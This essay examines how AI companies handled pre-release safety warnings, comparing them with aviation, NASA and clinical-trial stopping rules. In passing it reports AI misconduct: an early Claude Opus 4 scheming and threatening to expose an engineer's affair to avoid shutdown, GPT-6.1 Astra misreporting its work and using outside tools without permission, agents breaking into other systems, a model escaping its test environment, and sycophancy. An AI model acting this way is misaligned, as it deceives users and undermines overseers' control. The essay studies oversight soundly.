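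Before a release, OpenAI checks a model in several ways.

| Check | What it covers | What it found in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Sets of questions on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing on sycophancy, which no test tracked |
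| Expert testing | How the model feels to experienced staff who talk to it at length | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| A/B test | How a small number of ordinary users respond | Users seemed to like it |

People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing. Some expert testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had only this vague unease to weigh against good numbers, and it released the update because users in the trial had responded well.

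The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty version for up to five days.

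### Why the good results were weak evidence

Good evaluation results did not rule out sycophancy, because the evaluations did not measure it. The A/B test was even less reassuring. Many people enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic model may do better in such a test than a sound one.

Suppose that 10% of updates are sycophantic, and that sycophantic updates win their A/B tests 80% of the time while sound ones win 60% of the time. After a win, the chance that an update is sycophantic rises from 10% to about 13%. Suppose also that expert testers, who don't know the A/B result, feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 20% of sound ones. If they are uneasy about an update that has won its test, the chance rises to about 31%. These figures are invented, but whenever sycophantic updates win more often than sound ones, a win makes sycophancy more likely, so a company that treats the win as a reason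 to discount the testers is misreading the evidence.

OpenAI has its experts talk to each model partly to catch problems that automated evaluations and A/B tests miss, so good results on those tests were a poor reason to overrule the experts. The programmer Simon Willison made a similar criticism in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on the day the account appeared. He thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was putting the test results ahead of the testers' judgement.

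The A/B test was also a small staged launch, and a staged launch can only reveal faults that show up in what the company measures. It failed here because it mainly recorded whether people liked the model, and users seldom complain when a model tells them they are right.

### Which explanation fits

Honest misreading has the most support of the four explanations for going ahead despite a warning. The update's good results seemed to show that its behaviour was acceptable, and the testers had not said exactly what was wrong. But the managers knew the testers were uneasy, so they misread the evidence rather than overlooked it.

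Biased judgment probably played some part too. OpenAI describes its choice as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". This framing puts the burden of proof on the people who wanted to wait. A tester who thinks a model feels wrong cannot put a number on that feeling, just as Roger Boisjoly could not put a number on his fear of a cold launch. However, there is little sign of the biases linked to fixed dates. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so it had no public promise to keep.

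The evidence that the release was a reasonable gamble is mixed. OpenAI could return to the old version in about a day, which limited the harm from many possible faults. It also openly considered a delay, whereas the leaders of the HealthCare.gov project never formally discussed one. But a few more days of testing would probably have caused few problems, since nobody outside the company was waiting for the update. OpenAI could have asked the testers to describe what bothered them and then written a quick test for it.

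Self-interest is harder to assess. OpenAI gains when people enjoy using ChatGPT, while users bear most of the harm if it encourages them to do something foolish. Nothing in the company's account suggests that anyone weighed that gain against that harm, but a company would be unlikely to disclose this if someone had.

OpenAI concluded after the failure, when hindsight bias and outcome bias are both likely, that the release had been "the wrong call" and that the testers had been hinting at something important. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how many testers were uneasy, how strongly they felt, or how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well. If some of them disliked every update, their unease in April was a much weaker warning than it now seems. The better criticism is that the company relied on tests that could not detect the fault, and its managers could have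 known about this limitation before the release.

### Ten days for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Two months earlier, in mid-February 2025, Anthropic had faced a warning about a much worse danger. Senior members of its safety team told Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was days from release, might help people create biological weapons if it lacked the right safeguards. Bloomberg Businessweek reported this in a profile of Amodei that May.

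Several members of Anthropic's frontier red team, which looks for dangerous abilities in new models, were at a security conference in California and tested the model from a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts. Amodei joined by video. The staff offered to go without sleep and finish within 72 hours to keep the company on schedule. "If you do that, you will not do a good job," Amodei recalls telling them, and he gave them more time. After almost a week, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

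According to a later TIME investigation, as summarised by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, the alarm came from the results of a controlled trial. The red team spent hours on the results and still could not decide whether the model was safe. Anthropic then held the release for ten days. The two accounts place the conference in different Californian cities but agree on the main points.

The pressure to keep the date came partly from the testers, without any manager having to demand it. They were exhausted, or about to be, and had a deadline in mind, which is a bad state for judging ambiguous results. Amodei removed the deadline even though rivals were rushing out models and Anthropic was about to close an investment round that valued it at more than $60bn. He called the short delay "painful".

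Anthropic also had a procedure for this kind of warning. Its safety policy at the time required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make such a weapon. Until the safeguards were ready, the company had to weaken the model, block some of its answers or not release it. Anthropic had therefore already agreed to ask the question that the trial helped answer, while the testers at OpenAI had no agreed question that their unease could help answer.

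As far as anyone can tell, the warning was false, but that doesn't make the delay a mistake. In the invented example used to explain the delay rule, waiting was the right choice even though 97 out of 100 delays would reveal nothing to fix. A biological weapon could also do such great and permanent harm that even a small chance of it can justify ten days of tests.

### Two cases with less clear warnings

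Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined an early version. It found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, either publicly or internally. Anthropic disclosed this advice in the system card, its report on testing the model. The company attributed the behaviour largely to the early version's willingness to follow harmful instructions, which it reduced with further training.

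Anthropic launched the finished model on 22 May at its first conference for software developers (Fortune, 2025). The model had stricter safety measures than any earlier Claude model, but Goldman (2025) notes in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* that some people did not find them reassuring enough.

This is weaker evidence of restraint than the February delay. Developers train many versions of a model and expect to improve the early ones, so refusing to release one of them may not disrupt their plans. A better test would be whether Anthropic would have missed its own conference if the final version had performed as badly. The episode does show the value of asking outsiders early. Apollo gave its advice while Anthropic could still change the model, and the company could follow it without cancelling anything.

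In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of a model, although it had not reported any problem with it. The model was open-weight, so anyone would be able to download its weights (the numbers it had learned in training) and run or alter it on their own computers. OpenAI had already delayed the model by a month and was due to release it that week when Sam Altman announced that the company needed to run more safety tests and review some high-risk areas. He didn't know how long this would take. He explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," Silicon UK reported.

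OpenAI can reverse an update to ChatGPT, but it has to find any serious fault in an open-weight model before release, so each extra test is worth more. The company also had a commercial reason to hurry, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had attracted a lot of attention with its own open models that January.

Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay. Aidan Clark, who led the project, said that the team wanted a model it was "proud of along every axis", which could include general quality as well as safety. OpenAI released the model in August. Outsiders don't have the results of the extra tests, so they can't tell whether the tests changed anything.

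### Releasing part of a model

A company that doubts whether a model is safe for everyone can limit who uses it or what it will do. Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that its Mythos model was too powerful for public release. In the company's tests, Mythos had found thousands of unknown software flaws on its own, including some that human reviewers had missed for decades. The Next Web reported that an early version had also escaped from a closed test environment and reached the internet.

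Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company, quotes this remark and points out that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Keeping a model from the public does not remove the danger if the company cannot keep unauthorised users out.

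OpenAI partly held back GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026 it declared that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity danger under its safety framework. It began a wider release two days later but reserved the model's full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. The ordinary version refuses advanced hacking requests.

The warning about Mythos, and to a large extent about GPT-6 Astra, was that the model could do a dangerous job well, whereas the GPT-4o update behaved badly. A restricted release suits a dangerous ability better, because the company can let security staff use the model to find flaws while refusing access to other people. It works less well for a model that deceives its users or oversteps its instructions, because trusted customers would have the same trouble.

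### GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra had this second kind of problem. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it would not. The Wall Street Journal first reported this in an article that Mint republished. According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model did worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive, not always telling users honestly what it had and had not done. It also continued tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

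*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called the decision a delay, while the Journal wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release. OpenAI planned to work on the safety of later models instead, which suggests that it had given up on launching this one. Its pause in training other models that month was a separate decision.

Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily. Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to update some records, and the system refuses it access. A lazy agent would stop at once, while a persistent one might look for another way and, in the worst case, use a password without permission. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

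The GPT-4o update had a similar trade-off, since it made the model more pleasant to use but less truthful about users' ideas. However, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in April 2025, whereas in 2026 it had tests for deception and overstepping, so its researchers could compare the new model with the old one and show that it had become worse.

Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", a remark that CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also reports. If the shortfall was small, the decision to hold it back is more impressive than it looks, because in Liang's experiments people who narrowly missed a required minimum were often keener to carry on than people who had no minimum. OpenAI also passed up an obvious occasion for a launch, its annual developer conference the next day, where it had launched models before.

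On the other hand, OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier. Customers still had a new flagship to use, so dropping its successor probably hurt the company less than dropping GPT-6 Astra would have. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face in July, and it had just disclosed that others had reached government websites without permission. Another incident with a newly released model could have seriously damaged its reputation.

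Experts quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies groups of AI agents, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He said the available information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight of such decisions and a way to find out how companies make them. Without the test scores, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied a strict standard or almost any company would have halted the rollout.

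### Anthropic's announcements in November 2026

When Anthropic announced its training delay on 30 November, it also postponed the general release of some frontier models until it could better detect and prevent misuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Some news reports confused the two decisions. Nolan's (2026) article *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* describes the training delay, despite its headline.

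Neither decision followed a specific warning that the company made public. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that any extension of the training delay depends on whether the company is "satisfied" with its progress, so the company itself decides how long the delay lasts. Stopping before any alarm may have been wise, but the case can't show how Anthropic weighs a particular warning against a planned date.

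Tech Trenches argues that outsiders could not confirm the delay, because Anthropic had never published the original date and would not have to announce when training began. One useful piece of evidence for the delay is that on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had chosen to postpone training a new base model by more than a month. Because a false statement there could bring legal trouble, even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something.

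The same prospectus warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress and cost it revenue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports Anthropic's strategy by saying that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. But Anthropic kept selling new products during the autumn, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

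Investors did not seem to mind the delay either. Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Part of the rise may have come from a major index provider adding the stock that day, which forces some funds to buy it. Still, a company whose share price holds up after a delay has less reason to fear delaying again.

### What might separate the cases

The clearest difference between the two groups is the kind of evidence behind the warnings. The testers who doubted the GPT-4o update had only an impression, and OpenAI overruled them. The warnings about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the early Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6.1 Astra came from tests, and in each case the company held back the version concerned. The open-weight model is an exception, because OpenAI delayed it without reporting a bad result.

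Organisations can still ignore a warning backed by measurements, as CMS did when it opened HealthCare.gov despite its load test results. Companies may also prefer to publicise decisions to hold back a model when they can justify them with test results. A company that delayed a model because someone had a bad feeling about it might give a different reason, or none.

Severity separates the cases about as well as measurement does. Companies held back models that might help with weapons or hacking, or act without permission, and OpenAI went ahead with one that seemed at worst to have an odd tone. The effects of severity and measurement are hard to separate because companies build most of their tests for the dangers they consider severe. It would help to have cases where a tester had only a hunch about a catastrophic danger, and cases where a careful test found a minor fault. If companies held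 back the first kind of model and released the second, that would suggest severity matters more. None of the seven cases is a good example of either kind.

OpenAI also misjudged the severity of ChatGPT's excessive agreement in April 2025. It later acknowledged that this behaviour could affect people's mental health or encourage them to take risks, and that more people were asking ChatGPT for personal advice than a year before. A rule that only severe warnings stop a release depends on someone recognising which warnings are severe.

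Reversibility explains the open-weight delay well and may help explain why OpenAI was relaxed about an update that it could undo. It explains less about Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-6.1 Astra, which their makers could have withdrawn, unless it also includes whether the harm could be reversed. Anthropic could take a model offline, but anyone who had learned from it how to build a weapon would still know how. An agent might delete files that nobody can recover or send messages that nobody can recall. Most of the held-back models could have caused harm that would continue after they were withdrawn. The GPT-4o update could have done so too, if a user acted on its encouragement, but there is no sign that OpenAI saw this at the time.

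Public scrutiny was far greater in 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Scrutiny may plausibly have influenced decisions to hold models back, but it isn't necessary for such a decision, because Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet when almost nobody outside the company knew of the warning.

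Anthropic was days from releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI was days or weeks from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, yet both companies stopped. The update that went ahead had no announced date, so these cases give no support to the idea that a fixed date decides whether a release goes ahead. Its makers also considered that update the least important of the releases, and people may examine a small update less carefully than a flagship. OpenAI drew this lesson itself when it wrote that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

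There are only seven cases, and only one release went ahead in full, so all of these patterns could be due to chance. Some holds are also not entirely the company's choice. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was on hold in July 2026 while the company discussed its release every day, apparently with government officials. Counting that hold as a voluntary response to a warning might credit OpenAI with a decision it did not make alone.

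### Why nobody can estimate how often companies override warnings

One of the seven releases in the table went ahead in full despite a warning. This does not mean that AI companies override about 14% of warnings, because the figure depends on which cases become public, and the table does not include every public case. Even with a complete list of public cases, estimating the true share would require knowing how likely overridden warnings are to become public compared with heeded ones.

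| How cases become public | Share of warnings overridden |
|---|---|
| Both kinds are equally likely to come out | 14% |
| Holds are ten times as likely to come out | 63% |
| Overrides are ten times as likely to come out | 2% |

There are good reasons to expect bias in each direction. A company can win praise by announcing that it held back a model, but if it overrides a warning and nothing goes wrong, outsiders have no reason to ask about it. On the other hand, a release that fails attracts attention, as the GPT-4o update did. Many holds may also go unreported because they are routine, such as when a team finds a fault and spends another week on it.

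The account of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet delay shows how much outsiders depend on a company's cooperation. Bloomberg Businessweek got the story of the sleepless testers from Amodei. Booth writes in *Behind my first TIME cover* that he spent three days inside Anthropic's headquarters and interviewed nearly a dozen executives and researchers for his magazine's report on the company. Such access can produce accurate and revealing journalism, but a company is less likely to grant it for a story about a warning it ignored.

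Honest disclosure can also make a company look less safe than one that publishes little. Anthropic's 120-page report on Claude Opus 4 described a test with an invented company, in which the model often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. Many readers reacted with alarm, and Goldman worried that the backlash would lead other companies to publish less. In the weeks before Anthropic's report, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, and Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model came out.

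Longer reports do not solve this problem. Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Outside evaluators who work within a company could see more. Their access has been limited so far, which Mowshowitz thinks is partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. Tech Trenches reports that when the evaluation organisation METR studied the pace of research inside Anthropic that autumn, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

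Even with complete records, researchers would have to decide what counts as a warning. If every doubt a tester expresses counts, companies probably override warnings in almost every release, and often rightly. If only a failed safety test counts, the GPT-4o update would be left out of the table, because it had not failed one. To make a useful estimate, researchers would need to fix a definition in advance and list all the warnings that met it, including those before releases that went well.

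## Setting stopping rules and deciding who can enforce them

After deciding what counts as a warning, a company can use a stopping rule to decide in advance how it will respond to one. Executives in the valve experiments did better with a rule that someone else had set than with one they had written themselves, so wording alone does not make a rule work. A complete rule settles six choices, and organisations have made mistakes with each.

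| Choice | Example of what can go wrong |
|---|---|
| What to measure | OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it reviewed the GPT-4o update |
| Where to set the limit | NASA accepted more O-ring damage as the damage got worse |
| Who bears the burden of proof | Thiokol's engineers had to show that Challenger was not ready to fly |
| Who can halt the release | The security officer for HealthCare.gov could object but could not stop the launch |
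| Who can overrule a halt | NASA's booster manager waived a formal bar on flying six times in a row |
| What to record | CMS did not properly document its management decisions |

Airlines have a rule that settles most of these choices clearly, and their crews break it almost every time it applies.

### Why pilots land when the rule says to try again

As an airliner comes in to land, its speed, rate of descent, flight path and engine power should be within set limits, with the wheels and flaps in position. The Flight Safety Foundation advises crews to meet these conditions by 1,000 feet above the ground in cloud or poor visibility, and by 500 feet in clear weather. An approach that does not meet them is considered unstable, and most airlines then require a go-around, in which the crew climb away and try again.

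Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, report that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that in 95% to 97% of these the crew lands anyway. At the upper end of both ranges, 4,000 of every 100,000 approaches would be unstable. In about 120 of those the crew would go around, and in 3,880 it would land against its airline's rules.

To find out why, the Presage Group, a research firm, surveyed 2,340 pilots. Some had both gone around and landed from an unstable approach in the past five years. The researchers randomly assigned these pilots to describe either their latest go-around or their latest landing from such an approach.

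| | Described a go-around | Described an unstable landing |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the instability as risky or unmanageable (1 to 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Felt they had made the right decision (1 to 6) | 5.74 | 3.51 |
| Could not see the runway well enough | 19% | 10% |
| Met wind shear, a sudden change in wind | 20% | 13% |
| Had a wet, icy or otherwise contaminated runway | 12% | 6% |

Blajev and Curtis conclude that the pilots who landed were less aware of the danger, and that the industry has normalized the deviation. But the table also shows that the flights that ended in a go-around took place in worse conditions, so some pilots may have landed because their approach was less dangerous. The pilots who landed were also describing their state of mind from memory, sometimes years later, and knew that they had landed safely. Their regret is harder to explain in these ways, since people who had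 taken a risk and landed safely would have every reason to defend their decision.

Fear of punishment for going around does not seem to explain the unstable landings. Only 3% to 7% of pilots said their company reprimanded crews for going around, but fewer than half of those describing an unstable landing said it reprimanded crews for making one. Many also thought the limits were unrealistic. In a hypothetical exercise, pilots said they should be on the correct flight path by about 800 feet but could still correct their speed and rate of descent at about 500 feet.

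The pilots have a point, because going around has its own dangers. Crews reported a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits, in one in ten go-arounds. If all 4,000 crews in the example obeyed the rule, about 400 would face such an outcome instead of about 12. Whether full compliance would be worthwhile depends on how many accidents it prevented.

Blajev and Curtis estimate that a decision to go around could prevent 54% of all accidents. They multiply the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing (65%) by the share of those that a go-around would have avoided (83%). However, the 83% comes from a study of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway, and these make up only 33% of accidents. Applied to excursions alone, the 83% gives 27% of all accidents. Another analysis they cite puts the avoidable share of all approach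 and landing accidents above 80%, so the 54% estimate may be right, but the analysts judged each case knowing that it had ended in an accident. Just over half of the landing excursions also followed a stable approach. Following the 500-foot rule perfectly would not have prevented those, because the trouble began later.

Managers did little to enforce the go-around rule, partly because they did not know how often crews broke it. In a second survey of 128 airline managers, the 34 who estimated the industry's compliance put it at 20% on average, but the true figure was about 3%. Some airlines' monitoring systems also flagged an approach only if it broke more than one limit, although their rules required a go-around after one. The managers most worried about compliance tended to have the least power to change anything.

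Blajev and Curtis recommend rewriting the limits so that pilots find them credible, and setting managers a target for compliance. They want managers to follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. They think automatic alerts could be the most effective remedy, because an alarm does not depend on a junior pilot contradicting a captain. They also favour calls that pilots must make on every approach. If a pilot speaks only when something is wrong, silence could mean that all is well, that nobody noticed the problem, or that someone was afraid to mention it.

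The new guidelines would also allow some flexibility if the crew agree to it beforehand. For example, an airline might require a go-around if the aircraft has not touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. If the runway is long and dry, the crew could agree before their descent to extend the limit to ten seconds, but they could not extend it while landing. A couple of airlines told the researchers privately that nearly all their crews complied, so high compliance may be possible. The project's reviewers still wanted a trial of the guidelines before the foundation adopted them.

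A release review could require every reviewer to say "ready" or "not ready" at fixed points. This would keep managers from taking silence for agreement, as NASA's did the night before the Challenger launch.

### The cost of stopping too readily

A rule that stops releases too often also does harm, and people may learn to ignore it. Medical researchers have studied this problem in clinical trials, where they want to stop early if a drug is killing patients but not if the deaths are due to chance.

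Suppose a trial compares a placebo with a drug that has no effect. Researchers usually declare a difference if one at least as large would arise by chance no more than 5% of the time. If they look at the data once, at the end, they have a 5% chance of wrongly declaring a difference. If they look five times at equal intervals and stop as soon as a result passes the threshold, that chance rises to about 14%, as Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969. With ten looks it is about 19%. The risk grows because each look is another opportunity for an extreme result to occur by chance. Five looks at entirely separate data would give 23% (1 − 0.95⁵), but the risk in a trial is lower because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree.

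A false alarm can end the trial of a useful drug, or persuade doctors to prescribe a useless one. In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed limits for stopping a trial early that start very strict and relax as data accumulate. If a trial has five planned looks at the data, the difference between treatments at look k must be at least 2.04 × √(5/k) standard errors from zero to stop the trial. A standard error measures how much the result would typically vary by chance.

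| Look | Share of data collected | Standard errors needed | Equivalent threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

The overall chance of a false alarm is then 5% again. Only a very large difference stops the trial at the first look, while the final threshold is close to the usual one. But a real, moderate harm may continue for longer before it crosses the limit. Researchers can therefore make the limit for harm easier to cross than the limit for benefit, and accept more false alarms about harm.

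In many large trials, an independent committee of doctors and statisticians sees the interim results, but the people running the trial do not. If the trial's own doctors saw that the drug was slightly ahead, they might stop enrolling patients who could receive the placebo, or treat the two groups differently. The company paying for the trial also has money at stake. The committee can consider factors the formula omits, such as side effects or results from another trial. However, it usually only recommends stopping, and the company decides.

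In release testing, repeated looks can cause the opposite error, a false all-clear. If a team reruns a failed safety test until the model passes, the pass may be due to chance. A company can also get too many alarms by measuring too many things. If it runs 20 unrelated checks, each with a 5% chance of failing a sound model, a sound model will fail at least one of them 64% of the time. Staff who see an alarm before most launches will soon stop treating it as a reason to wait.

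### The 737 MAX after its first crash

On 29 October 2018 a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed.

Eight days after the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond if the controls pushed the nose down by themselves. It also decided that Boeing would have to change MCAS. On 3 December FAA staff estimated that if Boeing never did, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, even with the directive in force. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019 a second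 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing all 157 people on board.

The estimate became public through an investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report by the committee's Democratic majority staff, describes the decision as gambling with the public's safety and notes that 15 crashes in 30 years is an average of one every two years.

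That rate applies to the full fleet, which did not yet exist. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is about one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years of service. If about 350 aircraft flew for the seven months until July, they would fly roughly 200 aircraft-years, with about a 2% chance of a crash. The true figure might be twice that, because Boeing would have taken years to build the full fleet, so the 15 crashes would have occurred over fewer aircraft-years. An official who did this calculation could have regarded a short wait as a reasonable gamble, although a 2% chance of killing everyone on an airliner is high by aviation's standards.

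The estimate also assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly when MCAS failed. If one in four had responded incorrectly instead, and the rest of the estimate was right, the chance of a crash before July would have been about 40%. Some evidence suggested that pilots would do worse than assumed. In 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator, when FAA guidance allowed four. The committee found no record that Boeing had told the FAA. The fleet's record was another warning, because one aircraft had already crashed after at most about 340 aircraft-years of service. FAA officials may have thought that their directive had removed most of that risk.

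The burden of proof seems to have been on those who wanted to ground the aircraft. Steve Dickson, who headed the FAA by the time of the committee's hearing in December 2019, defended the decision not to ground it by saying that the agency had not known the root cause of the first crash. In a later written answer, he said the agency had known that a faulty sensor had set off MCAS. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that the design relied on pilots to intervene and that he did not know the details of the risk estimate. The committee never established which senior officials had known about the estimate, because the FAA would not say or hand over its internal messages.

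Before the crash, the FAA had limited independence from Boeing. Under delegated certification, some Boeing employees check on the regulator's behalf that the company's aircraft meet the rules. These engineers know the aircraft best, but their employer wants to deliver it on time. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), a House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing".

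A company can follow every step of a written procedure and still release something dangerous if the procedure does not require the right test. After the first crash, Boeing reviewed how it had tested MCAS and found several gaps, including a failure to reassess the system after making it more powerful. Boeing and the FAA both concluded that none of these gaps broke the rules. In response to the committee's report, Boeing told CBS News that it had learned "many hard lessons", and the FAA said it was already making improvements.

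### OpenAI's promise and its safety framework

After the GPT-4o update failed, OpenAI said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to stop. Until then, it had mostly used its tests for deception and hallucination to track progress, not to block releases. It also committed to "blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even if A/B tests looked good. It planned to add tests for sycophancy and an early trial for users who wanted to give feedback.

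There is not enough public evidence to tell whether OpenAI has kept this promise. It dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which fits the part about deception, but it based that decision on test results. The decision does not show what OpenAI would do if the results were good but testers were uneasy, as happened in April 2025. Outsiders might not have heard of such a case, whichever way the company decided, because OpenAI promised to publish each update's known limitations but not testers' objections. OpenAI also did not say in its announcement how many testers must be uneasy, how strongly, or who decides.

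OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers severe harms, gives more detail about who decides. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined the April 2025 version line by line. They used a method from the study of how objects shape behaviour, which distinguishes between allowing, encouraging, requesting and demanding an action. For example, a sign asking drivers to slow down counts as a request, and a concrete barrier counts as a demand.

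An analysis of OpenAI's safety framework found that it contains many requests but no demands. The framework calls for systematic tests in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It does not give the same priority to 21 of the 24 categories of risk in a database kept by researchers at MIT. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a person he designates appoints its members, sets the budget for the work and can reject its advice. He can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster" under the framework. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The framework's clause on competitors also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards.

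The analysis usefully shows who can overrule whom, but its main finding follows partly from the method. Coggins and colleagues say the framework is materially only a PDF file, and by that standard no company's policy could demand anything. They also say it encourages the release of models with "medium" dangerous capabilities, because OpenAI removed that category. Removing a label that had not triggered any safeguards looks more like allowing such releases than encouraging them. They studied the framework's text, not how OpenAI applied it, and acknowledge that they did not analyse other companies' policies or the effect of regulation.

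The analysis also appears to be out of date on one important point. It says that Sam Altman, the chief executive, co-leads the board's safety committee, and cites OpenAI's announcement of May 2024. That September OpenAI said that the committee would become independent, with Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University as chair and without Altman. It also said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Altman therefore has less power than the analysis suggests. But directors can use their power only if they hear about a problem in time, and they may depend on the managers they oversee to tell them.

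### Anthropic's promise to define the next level first

Anthropic's original safety policy, published in September 2023, was meant to prevent the company from choosing its limits after seeing the results. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, and higher levels required stronger safeguards. Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. For similar reasons, researchers running clinical trials choose their limits before they see any data.

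In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards without having defined level 4 as fully as it had promised. A spokesperson said that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later said that its current policy described the capabilities that would require level 4 safeguards. The original promise also included tests for early signs that a model was getting close to those capabilities.

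The wording gives Anthropic some defence. It applied level 3 safeguards as a precaution, without concluding that the model definitely needed them, so it could argue that it had not yet reached that level. It also followed its own procedure for changing the policy, which requires the board's approval and consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the company's main list of revisions did not highlight the promise's removal, so readers had to find it in a separate document that marked every change.

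Companies should be able to correct bad rules. A commitment to write detailed tests for a distant danger may prove impractical, and a poor test could be worse than none. But when a company drops a requirement shortly before it would apply, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is fixing a bad rule or avoiding one it does not want to follow. Anthropic made this change seven months before the release, which is better than making it in the final week. It could have made the change easier to judge by listing each abandoned promise, the reason for dropping it, and the name of the person who proposed doing so.

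### Outside evaluators and the law

Barkett and colleagues compare AI companies' control over their own safety tests to delegated certification at Boeing. They want each company to have a safety team that does not report to the managers responsible for the launch date. The team could delay or halt a release, and those managers could not overrule it. Staff would submit objections in writing, and the company would have to reply in writing. Outside evaluators would have guaranteed access, funding that does not come from the companies they assess, and freedom to publish.

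These proposals address the failures at NASA and Boeing directly, but nobody has tested them in an AI company. They may also lead a safety team to stop releases too often, a risk that clinical trials guard against. The team will probably be blamed for a harmful release but get little blame for a needless delay. Recording false alarms and their consequences would help a board notice if the team is stopping too often.

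Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators in September 2026, but access alone would not let the evaluators halt a release. Their access may also be partial, as it was for METR's redacted study of Anthropic. Before relying on embedded evaluators, outsiders would need to know whether the evaluators can see failed tests as well as final reports, whether they can publish without permission, and what happens if they object the day before a launch.

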